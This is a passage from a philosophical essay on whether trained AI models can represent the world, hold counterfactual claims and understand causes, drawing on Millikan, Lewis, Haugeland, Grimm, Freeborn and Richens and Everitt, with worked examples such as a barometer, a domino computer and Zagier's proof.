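A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to internal states, and Dretske developed a version for states that an animal acquires by learning. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. If the state's function is to track flies, a toad that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as a fly, even in a pond that none of its ancestors visited.

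Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions in much the same way, because settings that reduce prediction error persist and others disappear. Mutations are random and adjustments in training are not, but they think this doesn't matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They later wrote on the Brains Blog that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if training selected it for carrying that information. Text can supply the information because people who live in the world wrote it. The selection comes most clearly from fine-tuning, a later stage of training that rewards helpful and accurate answers. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

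On this view, a network can make mistakes by its own standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. If training gave the pattern the function of tracking the bridge, its activity during the experiment was an error, though the researchers caused it.

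One critic of the account, Cojocariu (2026), agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the relevant question is how states refer to things in the world, but considers it unsolved. One difficulty is that the same training history can support different descriptions of a state's function. Suppose the keeper of the weather station sleeps through one storm in ten and writes "no storm" for that day. After a low reading, a storm comes on 82% of days, but the log shows one on only 73.8%, so a well-fitted system forecasts 0.738. That forecast is about eight percentage points too low if the system's function is to track storms, but exactly right if its function is to track reports of storms. Training would have pushed a system that answered 0.82 down to 0.738, so selection favours tracking reports wherever they differ from storms.

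One answer is that a system may predict reports by tracking storms. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model has to predict the words of physics textbooks, and representing some physics would help it do so. Similarly, a forecasting system might have one internal state for whether a storm came, another for whether the keeper was awake, and a rule that combines them. The storm state would then persist because it tracks storms, even though training compares only the final output with the log. If the log also showed when the keeper was awake, one could check whether the forecast rises to 0.82 for those days.

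Fine-tuning does not remove the ambiguity. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so training favours states that produce true answers only if the raters check the answers or already know the truth. If every rater thought that barometers cause storms, training would favour a system that gave that answer.

Functions can also come from present use. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to an ability of the whole system. If a harbour installs the forecasting network to warn ships, the output's function is to track storms, regardless of what training on the log rewarded. But the harbour sets this standard, just as a barometer's maker and user decide what its needle should indicate. People can use the standard to call the forecast wrong, but that doesn't show that the network is committed to anything.

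Even a state that tracks storms may not be about what would have happened, because selection works only through cases that occurred. The true model and the needle model score equally well on the two-column log, so training cannot have selected one for having the direction of causation right. Millikan's theory helps a little, because it ties what a state represents to what explains its success, which can go beyond what selection could have tested. If a network's pressure state helped it to forecast because the pressure was low, the state represents low pressure and is false when a finger pushing the needle activates it. That is an error about the current air pressure, though, and a system can be wrong about what depends on what only if it has a state whose function is to track that dependence. It is more likely to acquire such a state if its training included pushed needles, or accounts of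 them, because confusing a pushed needle with an ordinary low reading would have made its forecasts less accurate.

So some trained models have a standard besides the data, but the premise still largely applies to a system trained only on observations.

### What makes a counterfactual true

If a state does represent what would have happened, something other than a record has to make it true or false. The best-known account is by David Lewis, in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). He considers possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. (If A is impossible, the statement is trivially true.)

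In a later paper, Lewis ranked the criteria for how close a world is to ours. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is matching actual events exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding even small violations. Approximate agreement counts for little or nothing. In the closest world where the needle stood at high on Tuesday, history therefore matches ours until just before the change. A small violation then moves the needle, and events follow the usual laws from there.

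A causal model, which reuses the chance factors inferred from the actual day, usually agrees with Lewis's account. For instance, both keep Tuesday's low pressure unchanged. They may differ when something happens by chance after the change.

Suppose someone had held the needle at high from noon on Tuesday, when it actually read low and a storm came. The causal model implies that the storm would certainly still have come, because the model keeps the chance factor for the weather at its actual value. Now suppose that the chance is real, and that at noon nothing had yet settled whether the low pressure would bring a storm. Then some worlds in which the needle is moved have a storm and others don't, though all of them share our history up to noon and obey the laws equally well afterwards. Holding the needle stirs the air slightly, so later weather in these worlds can match ours only approximately.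 If approximate agreement doesn't make a world closer to ours, worlds with and without the storm are equally close. It is then false that the storm would have come, although it would have had a 90% chance.

Lewis left open whether approximate agreement should count a little, because examples supported both answers. In one, from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds true, which supports keeping the result of the toss fixed, as a causal model does. Jonathan Schaffer later proposed that closeness should depend only on facts that the change does not causally influence. This makes Lewis's account agree with the causal model about the coin and the storm, but it relies on causation, which Lewis had hoped to explain in terms of counterfactuals.

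If the chance factor instead stands for a front that was already out at sea at noon, the front is part of the shared history, and both accounts predict the storm. One cannot tell from the equations alone which kind of chance they contain.

On either account, the standard for whether a counterfactual is true lies outside the training data. For Lewis, it is actual history and the laws of nature. For a causal model, it has to be the equations that truly describe the domain. If it were the learned model's own equations, the needle model would be right about pushed needles by definition. An answer can therefore be false even when there is no record to check it against. A sceptic can still doubt that the system is trying to meet this standard.

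### Holding some results to be impossible

John Haugeland's "Truth and Rule-Following" sets a stricter condition for having thoughts about a domain. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains it with Haugeland's main example, chess. Players need what Haugeland calls mundane skills, such as recognising a bishop and moving it diagonally. They also need constitutive skills, the ability to tell whether what they find accords with the standards that define the domain. Every such domain has an "excluded zone" of results that someone could recognise if they occurred but that the standards rule out.

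A chess program that has learned from millions of games to produce legal ones might be given a position from an old scorebook. White has a bishop on the dark square g5 and all eight pawns, including two on their starting squares, b2 and d2. The program suggests a sensible move for the bishop, but a good player sees that the position could not have arisen. White's dark-squared bishop starts on c1, where those two pawns block its only ways out, and they cannot have moved and returned because pawns never move backwards. The bishop cannot be a promoted pawn either, because White still has all eight. The player concludes that somebody copied the position wrongly and looks for the mistake.

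The program's games follow the rules at least as well as the player's, but the program does not respond to the conflict between the position and the rules. Similarly, if two barometers on one wall at the weather station show very different pressures, a program might average them, while a meteorologist knows that the air in one small room cannot have two such different pressures, so at least one barometer must be faulty.

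Haugeland thought that individual findings never conflict by themselves. "That is a deer" and, from closer up, "that is a cow" are incompatible only for someone who holds that deer do not turn into cows. Someone who abandoned this principle whenever it caused trouble could never discover that she had misidentified anything. So Haugeland also requires commitment to such principles. A thinker who seems to find something they rule out has to find out what went wrong and fix it, or eventually give up that way of describing the domain.

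He also argued that agreement with other people is too weak a standard, because it leaves no sense in which everyone could be wrong. A whole community can't be wrong about the proper greeting, which is whatever its members treat as proper, but it can be wrong about storms. This counts against any theory that defines a chatbot's errors as the answers its raters would reject.

Goldstein and Levinstein note that the network trained on Othello moves can predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game could reach, and they present this as evidence that it generalises. On Haugeland's view, this evidence leaves out what matters most, because the network gives no sign that anything is wrong with the board. A person asked for a move in an impossible position will also suggest one, so the behaviour is not decisive, but the person can usually object too. A programmer could add a filter that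 rejects impossible positions, but the filter would not look for a miscopied square or reconsider its own rules.

Jackman objects that Haugeland makes the standards immune from error. Haugeland says that to modify them is "to change the game itself". This is reasonable for chess, but people's ideas of what is possible in nature can be mistaken. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to say that there were never any cats. Jackman thinks it more natural to say that people had been wrong about cats. His criticism also applies to learned models. A system that firmly ruled out a low reading without low pressure would infer that the pressure had fallen whenever someone pushed the needle down. Ruling out some results helps a system find its errors only if it can also detect that it has ruled out the wrong ones.

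Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's demand in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what existing AI systems do "reckoning" and contrasted it with judgement. A system with judgement would distinguish the world from its own representation of it, defer to the world when the two conflict, and care whether its representation is right. Smith thought machine learning had greatly improved reckoning without producing judgement.

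Many people often fail to meet these conditions. As Jackman notes, almost everyone has some inconsistent beliefs. A beginner at chess may miss the impossible bishop and still know that she would have lost her queen if she had moved it to the next square. It would be odd to deny that she made a claim about how the game could have gone. Smith can reply that judgement is an ideal for human thought, which people often fail to reach. But then a system that falls short of it may still make claims.

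Grace Helton's account of belief suggests a lower threshold. She argues that believers are obliged to give up a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, so a believer must be able to revise its beliefs. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, which seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that such models still adapt to new information within a conversation, and that forgetting it afterwards doesn't disqualify them, since people forget too. The one-input storm network fails Helton's test because it has no way to take in the information that somebody pushed the needle.

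### What is possible in a language

A model can also capture some of what is possible in a domain without representing its causes. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models do this for language. They call patterns in what can, must or would probably happen "modal structure". Causal structure is only one kind. A model captures some modal structure if its predictions reliably extend to new cases.

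Ladyman and Nefdt compare language models with models of the solar system. Ptolemy's model predicted the positions of the planets well, although it wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Kepler's put the Sun there, which implies that Venus and Mercury show a full set of phases, like the Moon, because they orbit inside the Earth's path. Kepler described motions without forces. Newton added gravity as a cause but did not explain how it travels through space, which general relativity later did. They place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's.

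Part of the evidence concerns grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and still 82% of the time with up to four distracting nouns before the verb. Kallini and colleagues found that a small language model struggled with altered versions of English that no human language resembles. Results like these suggest that networks learn something about which sentences are possible, beyond a list of those already written.

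The philosopher Gabe Dupre doubts that text can reveal the mental system behind language. His example is a sentence that repeats "very" a thousand times, which grammar allows but nobody would write. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that predicting words is unlikely to uncover the mechanisms by which people produce language, but they think it can still reveal some of the structure of what people produce. Dupre's example is still a problem for a model that outputs probabilities, because a low probability may mean that a sentence is ungrammatical or only that nobody would bother to write it. Haugeland's chess player needs this distinction between what is impossible and what is unlikely.

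Capturing modal structure in this broad sense is also a weak achievement. The needle model does it for the weather, since storms continue to follow low readings on new days. Yet its predictions are wrong whenever somebody clamps the needle. Ladyman and Nefdt treat successful intervention as the usual sign that a model represents causes, and they reserve judgement on whether language models capture what is possible in domains other than language. Language is an unusually favourable case because the training text is made of language but contains only reports of storms.

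## Whether a correct causal model is enough for understanding

Suppose a system has all three barometer equations with the correct numbers, and its states are about pressure, needles and storms. It therefore answers observational, interventional and counterfactual questions correctly. Whether it understands the weather depends on what understanding requires besides being right.

A story by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard suggests that understanding requires more than a correct causal model. A family comes home to find their house burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes it. He now knows the cause, but Pritchard thinks he still doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

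### What the main accounts require

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions, where the differences come about through interventions. One example in Woodward (1997) is an explanation of the strength of an electric field, which shows both why one should have expected that strength and how it would change if the conditions changed. A correct causal model meets Woodward's condition completely, since it can be used to answer every such question about its variables. But three equations for the weather printed in a closed book can meet it too, and nobody thinks the book understands the weather, so meeting the condition isn't enough for understanding.

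In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm uses Woodward's questions to describe what a person must do with a cause to understand its effect. He defends the old view that understanding is knowledge of causes, but distinguishes two ways of knowing a cause. One can accept the sentence "faulty wiring caused the fire" because a reliable person said it, or grasp the relation itself by seeing that the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. He compares this with arithmetic, where someone can learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and from a teacher that this is necessarily true, and still not see that the sum could not have been anything else.

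In Grimm's view, if the boy sees that sound wiring would have saved the house, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. Similarly, a cook knows that onions make her eyes water, but a chemist also knows that chopping them releases certain sulphur compounds, so he can predict the effect of chopping another vegetable with those compounds, or an onion bred without them. On this account, a correct causal model is enough for some understanding. The barometer equations support only a little, because they don't describe how low pressure brings a storm.

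Grimm writes about people, and it is unclear what it would take for a machine to "see" a relation. The system can answer Woodward's questions, which Grimm treats as the ability characteristic of seeing a relation. But he also points out that someone can know all the relevant facts without connecting them. A father may know that his son has just eaten peanuts and is breaking out in hives, and not link the two. A system could fail in a similar way if it stored the right equations but didn't apply them to the case it was given.

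Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is so involves being able to follow an explanation, give an explanation in one's own words, draw the right conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. Her example is someone who has learned from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods. This person may not know what to say about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions.

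A correct causal model supports some of these abilities, since it lets one infer a likely storm from low pressure, or low pressure from a storm. It doesn't guarantee the others. A person who understands why pushing the needle brings no storm will also see why holding a match to a thermometer doesn't bring summer. The barometer equations contain no thermometer, so a system with only those equations could not make this connection, nor could it explain the equations to anyone. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that these abilities are the cognitive abilities already found in ordinary factual knowledge, rather than know-how, the practical kind of ability involved in riding a bicycle. If she is right, a system that really knew why storms come would not need a separate practical skill.

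Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa similarly argues that a good theory of explanation already covers whatever is worth saying about understanding. Strevens also thinks that an explanation should include only what made a difference. The needle's position made no difference to Tuesday's storm, so it doesn't belong in the explanation. A correct model of the atmosphere with ten million variables would contain what explains a given storm, but also much that made no difference to it. A system could look for the variables that mattered by changing each one in turn and checking whether the storm still occurred, but this fails in cases like Suzy's, where a backup cause would have produced the same effect. On Strevens's and Khalifa's accounts, then, a correct causal model supplies the material for understanding, but the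 system still has to extract the explanation.

Henk de Regt ties understanding to skill in using a theory. By one of his criteria, which Grimm quotes, someone who understands a theory can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". A physicist who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules sees at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder. A system that only calculates doesn't meet this criterion, even if every result is correct. Mitchell and Krakauer mention a similar, long-standing complaint that quantum mechanics gives physicists an effective way to calculate without a conceptual understanding. The criterion may not suit machines, though. People need this skill because exact calculation is slow for them, and a system that could calculate everything instantly might have no use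 for it.

Catherine Elgin argues that people often understand things through models that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the law helps people understand how gases behave, partly because it leaves out details that would hide the pattern. Elgin also argues that having a correct model isn't enough for understanding, because the person must be able to reason and act with the information and must be willing to revise it in response to evidence.

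A model can also be correct by luck. A network trained on the two-column weather log might happen to learn the true equations because of its inductive bias. Grimm illustrates Jonathan Kvanvig's view of such luck with a room full of falsified history books. Someone happens to pick the only accurate one and learns that the Comanches dominated the southern plains in the eighteenth century because of their superior horsemanship. Kvanvig thinks that understanding doesn't require knowledge, so this reader could understand the Comanches' success, and the lucky network could understand the weather. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Grimm holds, such luck threatens it.

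### A table, a room and a simulator

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, even if its replies are as good as a person's.

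A similar table for the barometer would need 27 rows to cover every possible intervention, because an experimenter can leave each of the three variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. For twenty variables, the table would need about 3.5 billion rows. A causal model of twenty variables needs only twenty equations, which are short if each variable has few direct causes.

The table contains the answers to Woodward's questions, and if abilities only require giving the right output, it has several of those on Hills's list. Most people would still deny that it understands the weather. But the table is not a causal model, so this doesn't refute the claim that a correct causal model is enough. Nothing in the table represents the pressure's influence on the needle. A printing error in one row would make only that answer wrong, whereas an error in the equation for the needle would affect every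 answer that depends on it. Block's machine therefore counts against inferring understanding from correct answers alone.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, bears more directly on this question. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that seem to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Now suppose that the rule book contains the barometer equations in symbols the man can't read. When a question includes the symbol for an intervention, he replaces the corresponding equation with a fixed value and works through the rest. The room contains a correct causal model and the man uses it for every answer, but he doesn't know that his work has anything to do with the weather.

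Many critics reply that the man is only one part and that the whole room understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand. In the weather version, he could calculate 0.5 for a pushed needle but would not connect a real barometer with his symbols. Adding instruments that turn changes in the weather into the right symbols would supply a connection. Searle thought this would not help, since the man would only receive more symbols that mean nothing to him. On a theory like Millikan's, the symbols could still have the function of tracking the weather, whether or not the man knew it. The disagreement is about what makes the symbols stand for anything, so someone who grants that a system's states are about the weather has already settled it in the system's favour.

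Finally, suppose a farmer owns a perfect weather simulator but can't follow how it produces its results. She can set any variable and see what would happen, or enter a past day's records and see what would have happened if a variable had been different. The accounts of understanding differ on whether she understands the weather and on whether the simulator does.

On her first day the farmer, like the boy after the fire, has a reliable source and little else. Once she has raised the pressure in a simulated storm and watched the storm disappear, she can see that the storm depended on the pressure, which Grimm would count as some understanding. She also has a thin explanation of the kind that Strevens and Khalifa require. She lacks most of Hills's abilities and fails de Regt's criterion, because she can't work out a new case without the machine. One could measure her progress by having her guess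 each result before she presses the button. If after a year she can usually say whether a change will make a storm more likely, she has learned a good deal of meteorology from the machine, though she still can't follow how it works.

The simulator, by contrast, has a correct causal model and derives every answer from it. It can answer all of Woodward's questions about its variables, so on a generous reading of Grimm it has considerable understanding. It can't put an explanation in its own words or apply the lesson of the needle to a thermometer. It never gets a result without calculating, and it doesn't meet Haugeland's requirement that a thinker notice impossible results and look for the mistake. Someone who thinks the simulator understands nothing must hold that at least one of these further requirements is essential.

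The farmer is not a counterexample to the claim that a correct causal model is enough for understanding, because it is the machine that has the model, not the farmer. The simulator is a counterexample only on the more demanding accounts of understanding.

### Freeborn's definition

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition meant to apply to machines as well as people. He calls what it defines systematic understanding. An agent has it for some property of a target system, such as whether a storm comes, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

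- Part of the agent works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
- Bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

A model is adequate if it is good enough for the agent's purposes, so it may simplify or distort. In Freeborn's example, a student studies a sample of radioactive barium with the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is the number of undecayed nuclei and λ is a constant. Real nuclei decay one at a time and by chance, and the equation gives only the expected number. But the student understands that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. The model tracks that number because it preserves this relation, which holds on average in the barium.

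Freeborn uses compression to separate tracking from memorising. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is the number of bits in the shortest description. In other words, describing the rule and whatever it leaves out must take less space than listing the data. Block's table doesn't compress the data because it is itself the list. Freeborn also suggests changing features of a case that don't matter to the property and checking that the prediction stays about the same. A complete table would pass this second test because it already contains the right answer for every altered case, so only the compression test excludes it.

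Bridge principles are the fixed routines that connect a model to its domain, such as a sensor that turns air pressure into a number and a rule that turns the model's output into a forecast. Freeborn counts them as part of the agent only if they run automatically and are already in place when people start using the system. The room with instruments has such principles, unlike the man who has memorised Searle's equations, and Freeborn allows that a whole may have understanding that its parts lack.

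The agent must derive the property itself, so cases in which an outsider reads off the answer don't count. Finding the pressure by probing a network isn't enough unless the network itself uses what the probe finds. By this standard, the simulator understands the weather, but the farmer doesn't if she only reads the screen.

A correct causal model meets all four conditions if it is compact, connected to its domain and in use. A much weaker model may meet them too, because Freeborn doesn't require causal tracking. He describes a stricter kind of understanding, in which the model would have to represent quantities such as P(S=1 | do(N=1)), but leaves it for later work. Whether the needle model has systematic understanding of storms therefore depends on which changes count as irrelevant. If the tests include pushing the needle, the model fails, because its forecast changes and the weather doesn't.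 Freeborn says the choice of tests depends on one's interests, so someone who cares only about days when nobody touches the barometer could credit the needle model with understanding. He calls his notion "thin" and doesn't claim that it covers the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

Freeborn thinks deep neural networks, which have many layers, often meet the four conditions, but their understanding is usually fractured. A common type of network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at the edges, like flat tiles covering a dome. Each piece can fit its own region well, but a small change to the input may cross an edge and produce different behaviour, even if nothing important has changed in the world. The network's internal variables also rarely match the natural ones. For example, it may have many units that each mix air pressure with the season and the time of day, rather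 than one unit for pressure.

The pieces may also be largely unrelated. Freeborn borrows Ioannis Votsis's term "monstrous" for a theory in which evidence for one part lends no support to the rest. A network might forecast storms on the coast with one set of pieces and storms in the mountains with another, even though the same physics governs both. More records from the coast would then not improve its mountain forecasts.

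According to Freeborn, such patchworks are common because a large network has room for them, gradual adjustment tends to reach them before anything more unified, and training provides little pressure to reorganise once the errors are small. Engineers can add that pressure, for example by penalising large settings, or they can build known symmetries into the network. Freeborn also admits that much human understanding is piecemeal. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

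The fractures in a patchwork model usually cause errors somewhere, but such a model could in principle be right in every case, including every intervention, and it would then meet Woodward's condition. Philip Kitcher held that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning. On his view, a correct patchwork would still provide less understanding than a unified model that gave the same answers.

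### The domino computer

Gupta and Pruthi give three examples of what a world model could leave out. One comes from Douglas Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), which describes a computer made of dominoes on springs. Each domino pops back up shortly after it falls. Chains of dominoes split, join and run in loops, so waves of falling dominoes carry signals and perform a calculation.

This computer tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that test whether 2, 3, 5 and other candidates divide the number. If one does, a wave of falling dominoes runs down a chain called the divisor stretch, and if none does, the wave runs down the prime stretch instead.

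With 641 dominoes in place, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. Someone who tracks every domino can explain that a particular one stayed up because its neighbours didn't fall, their neighbours didn't fall, and no wave from the first domino reached them. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this is accurate but think it misses the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime. They conclude that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal this.

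Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that the model merely has the wrong level of description, meaning that it describes its domain with the wrong variables. On this view, one could add "the input is prime" as a state and link it to the dominoes. They answer that if a state can stand for anything, no failure could count against the idea that world models amount to understanding. The model would capture understanding only because somebody had put it into the states.

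This answer is less convincing for a model that can handle interventions. If one domino is removed from the input stretch, a correct model of the dominoes predicts that a wave will run down the divisor stretch, because 640 is even. A higher-level model can make the same prediction with a single equation. Let N be the number of dominoes in the input stretch, and let D be 1 if the divisor stretch falls and 0 if it doesn't. Then D = 1 if N has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and D = 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary causal equation, since anyone can change N by adding or removing dominoes.

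Experiments can also show that a higher-level model is wrong. Suppose someone had proposed that the divisor stretch falls exactly when N is even. That rule gives the right result for every input from 640 to 644 but fails at 645, which is odd but divisible by 5. Describing a system in terms of abstract states therefore doesn't protect a model from being refuted, as long as those states lead to predictions that could turn out false.

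The higher-level model doesn't replace the lower one. If someone glues down a domino at the start of the divisor stretch, the dominoes beyond it will stay up for 640 as well. The model of single dominoes predicts this, but the equation for D does not.

The example still supports the narrower conclusion that a correct causal model at one level of description is not enough for understanding at another. A system could be right about every domino without representing the rule about divisors. It could simulate one input after another and produce any number of instances of the pattern without representing the pattern itself, much less knowing that it holds for all numbers. Gupta and Pruthi's worry about the states is also partly justified when an engineer writes in the rule about divisors by hand, because the engineer found the rule. A system that found it by experimenting with dominoes would deserve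 the credit.

### A proof and an atom

Gupta and Pruthi's example from mathematics starts with Henri Poincaré, who asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step is correct. He thought that for most people it doesn't. They also want to know why the steps come in this order, and until they do, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi treat a proof as a series of states with rules for getting from each to the next, since every proof corresponds to a computation. A world model of a proof would then only check the steps.

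Don Zagier's one-sentence proof from 1990 shows how wide the gap can be. It establishes that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13 it works like this:

- List the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = 13. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
- Apply a rule that turns (1, 3, 1) into (3, 1, 1) and back, and leaves (1, 1, 3) as it is. For any prime of this kind, the rule pairs off all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd.
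- Now swap y and z in every triple. This also pairs them off, and since their number is odd, at least one must stay the same, which means that its y and z are equal. Here it is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

The pairing rule has three formulas, and which one applies depends on how x compares with y − z and 2y. Anyone who knows a little algebra can check that it works, but it is much harder to see why anybody would have thought of it. Gupta and Pruthi report that many mathematicians who can easily verify the proof struggle to understand it. They draw on Jeremy Avigad's list of what people who understand a proof can do. Checking each step doesn't enable a reader to do any of the things on this list, such as picking out the key steps, explaining why a step is natural, or summarising the strategy.

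This is a good argument against equating understanding with tracking states, but it has little bearing on causal models, because proofs are not causal systems. The equation x² + 4yz = 13 doesn't cause its three solutions, and nobody can intervene to give it a fourth. A system might have a correct causal model of every domain that has causes and still be very bad at understanding proofs, just as a good meteorologist might be.

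The remaining example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, as Karl Popper discussed it. Heated hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Classical physics predicted a continuous spread of frequencies. In 1913 Bohr proposed that electrons can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that when an electron jumps to an inner orbit, the atom emits light at a frequency that corresponds to the energy the electron loses. Popper thought that someone who learned about the orbits but didn't know that Bohr wanted to explain the lines would not understand the theory as a solution to a problem. Gupta and Pruthi add that a system might simulate the jumps perfectly and still not understand the theory in this way.

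But Popper was writing about what it takes to understand a theory, which is different from understanding atoms. A model of hydrogen has to include the light, but it doesn't have to include Bohr's reasons for proposing the orbits, which are facts about physics in 1913. A model with electrons but no light is missing an effect, and once the light is added, the model can be used to answer questions about the spectral lines. For example, hydrogen's red line comes from electrons jumping from the third orbit to the second, so the line would disappear if there were no third orbit. A student who can work this out understands something about hydrogen even if she has never heard of Bohr's problem.

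Bohr's atom is also a poor test of whether a correct causal model is enough, since it isn't correct. Physicists abandoned the idea that electrons travel around the nucleus in fixed orbits long ago. If the model still helps the student understand the spectrum, that supports Elgin's view that a false model can provide understanding.

### Understanding without causes

Proofs do count against the claim that a causal model is necessary for understanding. Some mathematicians understand why 13 is the sum of two squares, and there are no causes for them to model. They can even answer a version of Woodward's questions. If the prime were 7 instead of 13, Zagier's method would have no triples to work with. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and adding 4yz doesn't change the remainder. Since 7 leaves a remainder of 3, no triple satisfies x² + 4yz = 7. Someone who sees this knows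 what the result depends on, although no intervention could change it. *General Interventionist Theory*, a chapter by a philosopher at Leiden, builds on this resemblance to try to extend Woodward's theory from causal explanations to mathematical ones.

Grimm discusses examples from outside mathematics. St Francis was good because he was benevolent, but his benevolence was part of his goodness, not a cause of it. Jaegwon Kim pointed out that Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates' death, which also seems different from one event causing another. Grimm says we can either stretch the word "cause" to cover every kind of dependence or say that understanding is knowledge of dependencies, of which causes are one kind. He thinks this choice is only about terminology.

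The choice of definition matters more for the claim that understanding requires a causal model. If "cause" covers every kind of dependence, the claim is plausible, but it means only that understanding something requires grasping what it depends on. If a causal model has to be a set of equations that someone could intervene on, the claim is false for mathematics.

Some explanations are non-causal even in domains that have causes, so limiting the claim to those domains does not exclude them. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who sees this can understand her failure without knowing how she handed out the strawberries, since no method would have worked. A causal model could include the number of strawberries, because she might have had 24,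 but it could not include an intervention that made 23 divisible by 3. Similarly, somebody can add or remove dominoes in the domino computer, but nobody can make 641 not prime, so understanding why the divisor stretch stays up takes some arithmetic as well as a model of how dominoes fall.

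## Whether reliable behaviour requires a causal model

Most people judge a system by what it does, because they can't see its internal states. Good forecasts under familiar conditions are weak evidence of a causal model, since the needle model also forecasts well as long as nobody touches the needle. Good decisions under a large enough range of changed conditions are much stronger evidence. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost every environment that meets their assumptions, an agent (any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal) must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment to make such decisions.

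The idea that reliable behaviour requires a model predates the proof. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often read as showing that every good regulator of a system must have a model of it. As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem shows only that at least one optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. That condition could be trivial, since a regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet it.

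### The setting and the three theorems

The environment is a causal model with finitely many variables, including every common cause. The agent sees some or all of these variables and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the gap between its average payoff and the highest average payoff possible.

Somebody then changes the environment by fixing a variable, shifting it by a set amount or swapping its values, without regard to the other variables. Changes can also be mixed, so that one happens with a known probability and another happens otherwise. The agent knows what the change is but has to decide without practising in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor moving to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't hand out drugs at random to see what works.

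The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of forecasting a storm but not of steering a ship. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and they expect the result to extend to other cases. The second is that the best decision depends on the environment. Someone who was paid for every storm forecast, right or wrong, would do best to forecast a storm every day, without needing to know anything about the weather.

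Under these assumptions they prove three theorems:

- If the agent always makes the best decision under every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its payoff.
- If the agent's shortfall never exceeds a small amount δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow at most in proportion to δ.
- In the other direction, a correct causal model is enough to work out the best decision under any change and for any payoff that depends on its variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small amount ε, the resulting shortfall grows in proportion to ε.

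A variable can influence the payoff through what the agent sees. If a forecaster reads the barometer, the model must include the needle, because the needle affects her forecast.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments, in the same sense that the causal hierarchy theorem does. One exception is an environment where a cause changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average. Changing that cause would never change the best decision, so no decision could reveal it.

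### Reading a model off a series of bets

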